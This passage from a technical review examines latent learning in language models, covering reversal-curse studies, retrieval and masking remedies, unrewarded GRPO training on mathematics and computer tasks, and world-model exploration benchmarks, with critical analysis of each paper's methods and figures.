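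They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, with ten attempts at each question. The second test used only the pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, so it knew these facts in one direction. GPT-4 may have done worse on the second test because it had learned to avoid revealing personal information, but Llama-1 base models had the same difficulty. In Calderon and colleagues' later test on Wikipedia facts, GPT-5 showed a much smaller gap, but the web probably states many of those facts in both orders.

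### Four versions of one question

Lampinen and colleagues treat the reversal curse as one case of a general failure. They argue that a model learns information only as far as its current task requires, and later applies that information only if the new task cues it, explicitly or by association.

Their formal sketch describes a training example as an input x, a task t and the correct output f(x, t). Let x be the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and t the question "Who did Plato teach?" Let t′ be a different question, "Who taught Aristotle?", and x′ a prompt without the sentence. If a model trains on x and t, they predict:

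| Question | With the sentence in the prompt (x) | Without it (x′) |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? (t) | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? (t′) | Correct | Usually wrong |

The three successes rule out simpler explanations for the failure. Answering the forward question without the sentence shows that the model has stored the fact, and answering the reversed question with the sentence shows that it can work out the answer.

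Lampinen and colleagues accept that models generalize. A model that has learned a task can usually do it on new inputs, and it can pick up associations that happen to give the right answer to a new task. They predict failure only if the new task t′ is "sufficiently different" from the learned task t. They don't define that phrase, which makes the theory harder to refute, because any success can be attributed to a similar task or a helpful association. They offer the sketch as an intuition rather than a full definition, and acknowledge that ordinary text has no clean boundary between input, task and output.

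### Codebooks, reversals, categories and mazes

To test the idea, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on generated data. One dataset had 4,096 codebooks. Each codebook assigned one of 128 outputs to each of 40 input symbols. For each codebook, the model trained on a list of its pairs, 64 encoded messages without the list, and 64 with it. Some pairs appeared only in the lists. The model could recite these pairs, but without the list in the prompt, it scored close to zero on messages that used only those pairs.

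The reversal dataset had 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an opposite, such as "fiercer than" and "meeker than". The model trained on all 20,000 forward statements and 19,800 of their reversals. An eighth of its training examples put a statement next to its reversal. It still scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals.

Training may have made those 200 answers less likely. Each entity had only one partner in each relation, so it was the right answer to a given reversed relation only once. If the researchers held out that one case, the entity was never the right answer after that relation in training, and every other example of the relation lowered its probability. To pass the test, the model would then have had to overcome this effect as well as make a new inference. The same could be true of other tests that hold out a reversal.

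A third dataset used more natural text to describe a tree of 1,100 entities and categories. The test questions had 64 options, so guessing would be right about 1.6% of the time. The model did fairly well even on reversals when associations could point it to the answer, but worse when the wrong options shared those associations.

The last test is the closest to the rat experiments. Each maze held 20 objects. During training, an agent had to find 15 of them but never the other five, though it passed those five many times. It could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it. In one version, agents learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes. In the other, they learned by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes and also had to reconstruct what they saw, so they could not learn to ignore the unused objects. In both versions, agents were much worse at finding the five objects than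 the 15. They did better than the models in the codebook and reversal tests, but partly because an agent can find an object just by wandering.

### Retrieval that is told what to fetch

Lampinen and colleagues then tested *oracle retrieval*, in which they added three to seven earlier documents or maze runs to the prompt during both training and testing. At least one was relevant, and in most of the tests the rest were random. The training loss excluded the added text. With retrieval, the models did very well on the held-out codebook pairs and reversals. They improved in the mazes but remained far from perfect, and they gained less on the category questions.

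The improvement came from the content of the added text. Adding only irrelevant documents did not help, and neither did training the ordinary model on larger batches. But the models also needed practice at using a prompt. When the researchers removed the training examples that put both directions of a relation together, the retrieval model scored only about 12% on held-out reversals. Without similar practice on codebooks, its score was about 6%. Training had therefore required the flexible use of a prompt that makes in-context learning look so different from learning in the weights.

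Oracle retrieval largely removes the difficulty it is supposed to solve, because it puts "Plato taught Aristotle" back into the prompt, where the model could already answer the reversed question. A real system would have to find the right document among millions, often before it is clear what makes that document relevant. In the imitation version of the mazes, the researchers even had to select earlier routes that started at or near the agent's current position. They acknowledge that they avoided the problem of finding the right memory. Their result shows that the training text contained enough information to answer, but not whether the model's weights did.

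### Remedies that make the answer a training target

Other researchers have tried to fix the reversal curse by changing the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in missing passages. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

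Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied why such methods work. They tested two kinds of *masking*, in which training hides part of a sentence and the model has to supply it. One kind used models that can use the words on both sides of a gap, while the other used ordinary left-to-right models, which were given the sentence with a gap and had to write it out in full. In the table, the source is the first item in the training sentence, such as Plato in "Plato taught Aristotle".

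| Test of reversal | Model sees both sides of the gap | Left-to-right model sees the gapped sentence first | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on all three. The first two columns don't fairly compare the methods in the last two rows, because one used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and the other used Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The last column is more informative, and shows that the benefit disappeared when the researchers never hid the source.

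This makes sense, because filling the gap in "___ taught Aristotle" means answering the reversed question. Masking turns one training sentence into two tasks, including the one in the test. The models did learn from text without reward, but their training now required the information being tested.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a shared representation of each fact by recording a model's activations just before it answered the forward question and just before it answered the reversed one. The two sets of activations were far apart. Given the difference between two sets of activations, a simple classifier could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. For the left-to-right models, those two facts could be entirely unrelated. They conclude that the models had probably stored the two directions as separate entries.

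The evidence for separate storage is suggestive at best. The model was about to produce different words in the two cases, so its activations would probably have differed even if both answers came from one stored fact. The researchers reply that a fact and its reverse should still be more alike than unrelated facts, but they acknowledge that their classifier could miss a more complicated connection.

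### A case without the reversed question

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) report some success in reducing the reversal curse without training on reversed facts. They added statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", to the training data, and proved that this helps in a one-layer transformer under certain assumptions.

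The idea is easiest to see with one couple, Alice and Bob. Suppose the model stores the strength of each link from an input name to an output name in a two-by-two table:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Output: Alice** | p | q |
| **Output: Bob** | r | s |

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a strong link r, say 1. Among the tables that fit the data, gradient descent in this model favours one with a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the table's singular values, which is a measure of its complexity. If training requires only r = 1, the other links stay at zero, and the norm is

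1 + |q|

This is smallest when the reverse link q is zero. If the added statements also require p = 1 and s = 1, the norm for q up to 1 becomes

√(4 + (1 − q)²)

This is smallest when q = 1, so the simplest table now includes the link from Bob to Alice. The example omits the relation words, which the full proof includes. The proof also assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite representations and that the model attends equally to the name and the relation.

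Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a real model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 100 randomly matched couples, but it never learned the reversed facts from simple statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". It often gave Bob as the name of Bob's wife. When they replaced those statements with ones of the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the forward facts six times, the model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone.

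The successful version gave the model more help than the simple theory suggests by making Alice the correct answer to a question about a wife, though never in response to Bob's name. The model still had to connect "Alice's husband" with Bob, so this is better evidence of inference than the masking results. But the effect is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names and 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, and the researchers used the best-scoring value in their main experiments.

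### Word order or word meaning?

Reversing a fact can change both the order of the names and the word for the relation, as when "A is the father of B" becomes "B is the son of A". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated these two changes by training small models from scratch on generated text about invented people. The text stated the relation from both sides for most families, but from only one side for 500 test families.

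The researchers then asked questions such as "Who is the son of A?" when the training text had said only that A was the father of B. This question uses a new relation word, but A still comes before B. In the best settings, the models answered more than 95% of these questions correctly. They did far worse when the question reversed the order of the names. The gap was similar for relations such as "friend", which use the same word in both directions. It nearly disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

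A *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, also answered forward and reversed questions about the people in its training text almost equally well. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models fail at reversal mainly because of word order, not because they fail to learn what the relation means.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence that the models had learned what "son" means. With 2,000 training families, the same models almost always failed when the prompt stated a relation between new people and asked for its inverse. A model without a general rule could still have answered questions about the test families by association, because B's name followed A's in the training text. With 10,000 training families, models completed 95% of the inverse statements about new people, so they had learned some kind of rule. But with still more families, they got worse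 at questions about the test families, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of small models. Word order mattered whether the models used a rule or an association, since both worked much better in one direction.

### Knowledge that needs a cue

When a model answers a reversed question wrongly, training may have left no link from Aristotle to Plato, or it may have left one that the question fails to activate. Berglund and colleagues' probability test favours the first explanation, because the right name was no more probable than a random one, and even a weak link should have made it slightly more so. But the model still has the fact in its original direction and can use it when given the right cue.

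In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on the invented celebrities and asked them both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows the range across models.

| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name (reversed) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
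| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Description (reversed) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

Scores on open questions measure word overlap with the correct answer, not the share of questions the model answered correctly. When the training facts put the name first, showing the model four names raised accuracy on the reversed question from almost nothing to about 70%. A model can do this without a reverse link by starting from each name, recalling the description that followed it in training, and checking which name fits.

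The description-first facts support this explanation. The models could usually produce the right name when asked directly, but did no better than guessing when they had to choose it from four options. Lin and colleagues argue that models tend to start from the names in a question, which doesn't help if they have only learned to go from description to name. When the researchers asked for the relevant fact before the answer, the models usually stated one that began with a name. One model credited an invented composer's underwater symphony to another person on the list. Co-occurrence alone can't explain the pattern, because names and descriptions appeared together in both groups of facts.

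A multiple-choice test can therefore make a fact seem more or less available than it is in open recall. Calderon and colleagues found that models recognized reversed facts as easily as forward ones, but this does not necessarily mean the models had stored both directions.

### Recovering a fact by reasoning

A model that can write out its reasoning may be able to supply its own cues. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned the model on documents about invented categories. They then trained it on a few examples of useful reasoning, written by another model that could see the answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

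The documents described two separate sets of categories, and the researchers gave reasoning examples and rewards for only one set. On the other set, the model had to apply its new way of reasoning to facts it had learned only from text, and it did about as well as on the first. It was especially good at questions it could answer by chaining facts, such as concluding that dogs are warm-blooded because dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. On some of these questions, it did nearly as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt.

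Reward alone doesn't explain this, because a comparison model that received the same kind of reward but had to answer without reasoning did worse. Another model was trained on extra documents that spelled out inferences from the first set, but this did not help with the second set, which had no such documents. The rewarded training seems to have taught the model how to search for facts it had already learned, although the original model had already been trained in reasoning.

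Strict reversals, which a model can't answer by chaining other facts, remained hard. Chaudhry and colleagues tested these with both the invented celebrities and the categories. When the question gave a description, such as a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model proposed one name after another, recalled the description of each, and stopped when it found a match. This method is easy when the question offers four options, but here the model had to come up with the right name itself. To help, the researchers had already trained it to produce random names from the list. It still often misjudged whether a name matched, and its first-attempt success rate was low. The version without reasoning failed even with 16 attempts.

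In the celebrity test, the reasoning that earned a reward could have leaked the held-out names by mentioning them. The researchers think this had little effect, because first-attempt scores were similar on the strict reversals in the category test, where they had prevented such leaks.

The codebook failure looks more like a problem of access. The model could recite a codebook from memory, and it could encode a message when the codebook was in the prompt. Reciting the codebook first would have given it everything it needed, but it failed because the test required the encoded message immediately. The model had learned the pairs but couldn't use them without a cue, whereas the reversal models seem never to have learned a direct link in the other direction.

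### How far the negative results reach

Lampinen and colleagues' models were small and trained only on artificial data, so they may have lacked tendencies that larger models acquire from more varied text. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that variety matters. With 10,000 training families, models completed 13.5% of the inverse statements about new people when the training data had one version of each family's text and 95% when it had ten. Strict reversal failures also occurred in the largest GPT-3 and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, so size and pretraining don't remove them. We know less about whether the codebook and maze failures would persist in large pretrained models.

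The positive results on out-of-context reasoning are harder to reconcile with the theory. GPT-3 sometimes answered in German after training only on descriptions of the Pangolin chatbot, although training had never required it to act on them. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the names in the prompt may cue German through a chain of associations, and that the success rates are usually low. This is plausible, but if following an association through several documents doesn't count as latent learning, the theory covers only inferences that have no such path, which makes it less surprising.

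In the hidden-city experiment, nobody trained the model to name City 50337, but knowing that it was Paris helped the model predict thousands of distances during training. Knowing who taught Aristotle doesn't help in this way if the model only ever has to predict whom Plato taught. This difference may also explain why practice questions helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models answer questions about other people whose biographies they had seen. Both the biographies and the practice questions had trained the models to go from a name to a detail, and the test questions went in the same direction.

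On this view, a model can learn information that no training question requires if that information helps it predict other training text. Researchers could test this directly by arranging the training text of two models so that the reverse link improves other predictions for only one of them, then giving both models the same reversed questions.

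## Exploration without reward, followed by a test

Most of the models described so far learned from text that others had written. A closer equivalent to Tolman's rats is a model that trains on its own ungraded answers, or one that acts in an environment and observes what happens.

### How GRPO uses scores

The main experiment with unmarked answers modifies GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that gives each answer an advantage based on how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same question. To turn advantages into a change of weights, the training program computes a ratio for each token:

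ratio = the token's probability under the current weights / its probability when the model wrote the answer

The program then adjusts the weights to increase the average, over all sampled answers, of

(1 / length) · Σ over tokens [ min(ratio · A, clipped ratio · A) − β · D ]

A is the advantage. If it is positive, raising the ratio makes this quantity larger, so the tokens of a good answer become more probable. The clipped ratio can't go above 1 + ε or below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, making a good token more than 20% more probable doesn't increase the quantity any further until the program samples new answers. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance. Dividing by length gives long and short answers the same total weight.

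In ordinary GRPO, a constant reward makes every advantage zero and so teaches the model nothing.

### Training on unmarked answers

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, did not grade the model's answers and set the advantage of every token to 1. Training then raises the probability of whatever the model wrote, right or wrong. Ordinary prediction training also gives every text a weight of 1, but uses text written by others.

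The researchers used six instruction-tuned models and mathematics problems from two standard training sets. They trained each model without rewards, with rewards for correct answers, or first without rewards and then with them. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded | Rewarded | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8% | 12.1% | 22.2% | 23.8% |
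| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5% | 30.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 43.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

Every model improved without rewards, and every model trained in two stages finished slightly ahead of its counterpart that had rewards throughout. Xiong and colleagues conclude that language models show latent learning, as Tolman's rats did. They suggest that the unrewarded phase lets a model organize its knowledge without being steered towards whatever earns a reward.

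### Why the first update favours short answers

The paper doesn't examine which answers its unrewarded training favours, but we can work this out for the first update. At that point the current weights are the ones that wrote the answers, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The model is also identical to the reference model, so the gradient of the penalty is zero. Write p(o) for the probability of a whole answer o and |o| for its length in tokens. With an advantage of 1, the expected gradient is

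Σₒ p(o) · (1/|o|) · ∇ log p(o)

= Σₒ (1/|o|) · ∇p(o)

= ∇ Σₒ p(o) · (1/|o|)

The second line uses p · ∇ log p = ∇p. The last line is the gradient of the average of 1/|o|, so the first update is, on average, the same as if each answer's reward were 1 divided by its length.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write an answer of 100 tokens or one of 400. Dividing by length gives implied rewards of 0.01 and 0.0025, so training shifts probability towards the shorter answer. Without this division, training would favour neither answer on average. The expected gradient would be Σₒ ∇p(o), which is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1.

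This calculation covers only the first step and the average over all possible answers. A real batch contains only a sample of those answers, which pushes the model in a partly random direction, and later steps add clipping and the penalty. Shorter answers could easily score higher if long ones drift off topic or hit the length limit, which was 3,072 tokens in the mathematics training, but the calculation doesn't prove that the models improved by writing less. To test this, researchers could compare answer lengths before and after training, or repeat the experiment without dividing by length.

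### What the theorem assumes

Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that unrewarded training improves a model. They suppose that each possible next token has a hidden quality, and they assume that the sampling model, which writes the answers, already leans towards better tokens than the reference model does. More exactly, the ratio of a token's probability under the sampling model to its probability under the reference model must never fall as quality rises. The best update then gives each token the probability

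p_new = min[ (1 + ε) · p_sampling, τ · p_reference ]

where τ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The theorem states that the expected quality under p_new is at least as high as under p_reference.

The result depends mostly on the assumption. For example, in a choice between one good token and one bad one, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5 and the sampling model might give them 0.6 and 0.4, with ε set to 0.2. The bad token can then have a probability of at most 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48, which leaves 0.52 for the good token. This is better than the reference model's 0.5, but only because the sampling model had already moved to 0.6, and the update reverses most of that gain. The appendix also claims an improvement over the sampling model, which this example contradicts.

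At the start of training the two models are the same, so the formula returns the reference model unchanged, and "at least as high" means exactly as high. The theorem therefore can't explain how the improvement begins. The proof also omits the division by length, treating it as a constant that makes no difference. But length varies between answers, and without dividing by it the first update would have no direction.

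### How firm are the mathematics gains?

The experiments could still show a real effect that the theory doesn't explain, but the published scores leave a lot of room for doubt. Xiong and colleagues report each trained model at the checkpoint with the best average on the six benchmarks, so they compare the best of several results with the untrained model's only result. Scores can differ considerably between checkpoints. On the Minerva benchmark, the unrewarded Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.1% at the checkpoint with the best average and 42.3% at another.

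The average also gives small tests as much weight as large ones. On AIME24, one of the six tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved two of the 30 competition problems before training and six afterwards. Averaged over six tests, that 13.3-point rise accounts for 2.2 of the 3.0 points the model gained overall. One more correct answer on AMC23, which has 40 problems, adds another 0.4. The model improved by 3.8 points on the larger MATH500 test and got slightly worse on the other three.

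Chance variation on the two small tests alone gives the six-test average a standard error of about

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 30 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 40) / 6 ≈ 1.8 points

The two-stage models scored 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than the models trained with reward throughout, so most of the individual differences are well within the noise. But all six differences favor the two-stage models, which is more impressive because it would happen only about one time in 64 if the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent.

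However, the two-stage models may have had more training. The researchers list 500 steps as the setting for both unrewarded and rewarded training, but don't give the total for models that went through both. If these models had 500 steps of each, they trained for twice as long as the models they beat, and there were probably more checkpoints to choose from. The paper also reports no repeated runs, so we don't know how much the results would change with a different random seed.

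The Llama models gained much more from unrewarded training, and noise can't plausibly explain a rise from 9.4% to 22.3%. More than half of that rise came from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems on which Llama-3.1-8B went from 23.0% to 64.4%. Its starting score is suspiciously low, because the smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 45.6% on the same test before any training. The 8B model is unlikely to be half as good at arithmetic as the smaller one, so something else probably held its score down, such as how it formatted its answers or a failure to stop after giving one.

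Training may have made the Llama models' answers shorter or more uniform, and so easier for a program to grade. In that case, it would have elicited a skill the models already had. The prompts make this more likely, because those in the Qwen training data included an instruction to put the final answer in a box, while those for Llama had no instructions about format. Researchers could check by counting the answers that the grader couldn't read, or by giving the untrained model a few worked examples. The Qwen gains need a further control, since even random rewards can raise Qwen models' mathematics scores, possibly in part because of contamination.

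### Mixed results on computer tasks

Xiong and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Qwen models that can read screenshots. Given a screen and an instruction, the model had to choose an action, such as clicking a spot or typing text. In the rewarded phase, a program compared this action with a recorded correct one and gave some credit for using the required format. The first test below measures whether the model finds the right thing to click, and the others measure how often it gets a whole step right.

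| Test | Model | Before training | Unrewarded | Rewarded | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | 3B | 62.2% | 71.8% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| ScreenSpot | 7B | 78.4% | 77.3% | 83.7% | 85.5% |
| GUIAct-Web | 3B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 73.9% | 87.1% |
| GUIAct-Web | 7B | 84.2% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| AndroidControl-High | 3B | 38.6% | 49.1% | 45.4% | 50.6% |
| AndroidControl-High | 7B | 56.9% | 56.2% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
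| GUI-Odyssey | 3B | 27.3% | 31.4% | 34.8% | 41.4% |
| GUI-Odyssey | 7B | 34.5% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 41.4% |

The smaller model improved a great deal without rewards, while the larger one got slightly worse on all four tests. The larger model did improve on some other tests, including a desktop software test where its score rose from 78.8% to 82.4%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's behaviour is less settled and so easier to change.

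Learning the output format may again explain part of the improvement. On GUI-Odyssey, the smaller model chose the right type of action 29 points more often after unrewarded training, but its accuracy in locating the target rose by only 7.7 points. A model could achieve most of the gain in action type by learning to use only the nine permitted action names.

Training with rewards lowered the larger model's scores on two of the tests. On AndroidControl-High, its score fell from 56.9% to 50.9%. The two-stage model scored 51.0%, but beating the rewarded model means little here because both did worse than the model before training.

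### Does the sudden improvement appear?

In Tolman and Honzik's experiment, the late-fed rats showed latent learning by catching up quickly after one meal. The equivalent for a language model would be a learning curve that rises much faster once rewards begin than the curve of a model rewarded from the start. Xiong and colleagues report final scores but no learning curves, so their results can't show whether this happened. A model that explored first could also finish slightly ahead because it trained for longer or started the rewarded phase with better formatting.

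Another difference is that the rats had a maze to learn, and at each junction they found out something they could not have known before. When a model answers a mathematics problem and nobody marks the answer, it gets no new information about mathematics. It sees new questions, but the training objective covers only its answers. It may become more consistent or better at using what it knows, but that is different from learning an unfamiliar maze.

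### Exploring an environment before a test

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) test models with a procedure called WorldTest. An agent first explores an unfamiliar environment without any reward. It can reset the environment any number of times and chooses when to move on. It then gets a scored task in a changed version of the environment.

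The researchers built 43 small worlds, most of them grids of 16 by 16 coloured squares. Some resemble simple video games, and others simulate things such as growing plants. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world comes with three tests:

- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent watches a sequence with part of the grid hidden and picks the hidden part of the last frame from six options.
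- In *change detection*, one of the world's rules changes at some point, and the agent has to report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
- In *planning*, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and it can no longer reset the world.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and tested six models, giving each model one attempt at each problem. The human baseline was 90.2% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model, scored highest of the six at 39.9%, followed by o3 at 27.5%.

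| Model | Masked-frame prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

Guessing would give about 17% accuracy on masked-frame prediction, so the weakest models had learned little they could use on that task. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than guessing.

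The human figure is the 80th percentile of twenty people's scores on each problem, not their average. The researchers chose it because many online participants make little effort. If five people solved a problem and fifteen failed, the human figure for that problem would still be full marks. People also watched a moving picture, while the models read lists of colour names. The gap is probably real, given its size, but it overstates the difference between a typical participant and a model.

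During exploration, resets and deliberate waits made up a quarter of people's actions, but less than 7% of the actions of each of the five models whose exploration the researchers analysed. After a reset, people often repeated nearly the same moves, as if to see the effect of one small change. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. In one of them, it inferred that the arrow keys moved a blue square in the opposite direction. During the test, the square moved without a key press, which a few waits at the start might have revealed.

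Warrier and colleagues measured how much of a world an agent had seen by counting the rules that took effect at least once while it explored. People triggered 92.5% of the rules on average, and the five models triggered between 69% and 83%. Each model tended to score higher in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. But the models saw most of the rules take effect and still failed most of the tests, so limited exploration probably doesn't fully explain their failures. Warrier and colleagues also found that models often kept their first theory of a world after seeing evidence against it.

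This is in-context learning, because the record of each model's exploration stayed in its context during the test. The models also knew in advance which type of test they would face, which the rats did not, so they could explore with that test in mind. The scores don't show how much exploring helped, because the models could also learn during the planning and change-detection tests. Testing the same models without exploration and comparing the scores would measure this.

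### How a consequence differs from a score

A consequence is what happens after an action, while a score rates the action against some goal. Suppose an agent booking a flight enters a past date and the website displays an error message. Training on this consequence teaches the agent to predict the message, but doesn't in itself make it less likely to enter a past date. Training on a score of zero does make that less likely, but teaches the agent nothing about how the website works.

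In symbols, an agent that learns consequences estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability that situation s′ follows when it takes action a in situation s. It can then work out how useful an action is for any goal g that puts a value on each outcome:

value of a in s = Σ over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) · g(s′)

If the goal changes, g changes, but the agent can keep using the same p. Seward's rats seem to have done something like this when they chose the arm that led to the box where they had just found food. An animal that had learned only that left turns earn food would need new rewards to learn a different turn if the food moved.

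The consequences of an action often show whether it succeeded. An agent trying to book a flight can learn from the error message that its action failed, so the message is feedback even without a numerical score. For an agent testing the website's error handling, the same message would be a sign of success. Whether an experiment is free of feedback therefore depends on what the agent is trying to do and how the training uses the agent's observations.

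### Training a model to predict what its actions do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained models on the consequences of their own actions. They began with expert demonstrations of tasks such as online shopping. At each step of a demonstration, they had the model propose several alternative actions, carried these out, and recorded what happened. In the method they call *implicit world modelling*, the model first trains to predict the result of each action:

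loss = −Σ log p(next state | current state, action)

This is ordinary prediction loss, because the states are descriptions in text. The model then trains on the expert demonstrations as usual.

In a second method, *self-reflection*, the model sees the results of its own action and the expert's, and explains why the expert's action was better. It then trains on the explanation followed by the expert's action. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with training on the demonstrations alone as the comparison.

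| Task | Demonstrations only | With prediction of consequences | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Tool use over several turns (BFCLv3) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tool use in several domains (Tau-Bench) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
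| Answering questions by searching (SearchQA) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Using realistic websites (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also beat demonstrations alone on every task for the two smaller models. All methods had the same number of training steps on a given task, so extra training can't explain the gains.

Self-reflection involves feedback, since the prompt states that the model's own action was worse than the expert's. Predicting consequences is closer to the rats' situation because nobody tells the model whether the actions it tried were good, although error messages are often a strong hint. The model learns what to do from the demonstrations, so any benefit from its own exploration has to come from learning what actions lead to.

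Further comparisons suggest that the consequences themselves matter. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on explanations of expert actions written without trying any alternatives, its score on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Trying more alternatives at each step steadily improved the models that learned to predict consequences. The researchers also used the explored actions as examples of what not to do, in a method that trains a model to prefer one response to another. This method scored 53.1% on WebShop, compared with 58.6% for predicting consequences, but its training was unstable and broke down within tens of steps, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

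A model trained to predict thousands of web pages becomes familiar with how the pages look, whichever actions led to them, and these comparisons don't rule out that this familiarity explains the improvement. Researchers could control for this by training another model on the same pages after shuffling which action goes with which result. If that model improved as much, the gain would come from reading the pages rather than from learning what its actions do.

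Zhang and colleagues also added a stage of GRPO with real rewards on three of the tasks, using the same settings and number of steps for each starting model. Models that had learned from their own exploration finished ahead of those that had trained only on demonstrations. The lead grew during the rewarded stage on ALFWorld and shrank in some other cases, but it never reversed. The earlier training was also equal in length, so longer training can't explain the lead, though it might explain the one in Xiong and colleagues' comparison.

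### Turning outcomes into lessons

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the model plays small text games without knowing the rules or having an expert to copy. In Frozen Lake, it has to cross a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it has to push a box onto a target. After each move, the game returns the new map and a description of what happened, such as hitting a wall or reaching the goal.

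The model then reads records of its past games and writes down general lessons about the rules and how to win. To get these lessons into the weights, the researchers use two copies of the model, a teacher that has the lessons in its prompt and a student that doesn't. The student writes a reply, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The improved model plays more games, and the cycle starts again.

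On Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B won 7.3% of its games at first, 23.8% with its own lessons in the prompt, and 31.1% after the first round of training. Lessons written by the larger Qwen3-4B helped it less, and it won 22.7% after training with them. On Sokoban, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.5% to 21.4% with lessons, but only to 7.8% with the raw records of its games. The model evidently needed to work out what its experience meant, not just have it in the prompt during training.

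Dong and colleagues averaged each score over ten random seeds and always used the final checkpoint, which makes these results more trustworthy than if they had reported the best of several checkpoints. However, they tuned the learning rate, the number of steps and the format of the lessons, and chose different values for different models and games.

The model received feedback in words, although the researchers call the method reward-free and no game returned a numerical score. The descriptions show whether the model succeeded, and the researchers prompt for lessons on the principles "behind winning and losing". The teacher, which the researchers compare to a reward model, also corrects the student's own replies token by token. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from outcomes without numerical scores, but it provides little evidence about learning without feedback.

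It is also unclear how well the model understood the games. Some of the published Sokoban lessons wrongly treat the box as an obstacle and include instructions to walk to the target. The same lessons include advice against walking into walls and making invalid moves, which is sound in almost any grid game. The model may therefore have won more often by avoiding illegal moves and heading for the target, sometimes incidentally pushing the box there, without learning the game's goal.

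## Training on random and self-generated rewards

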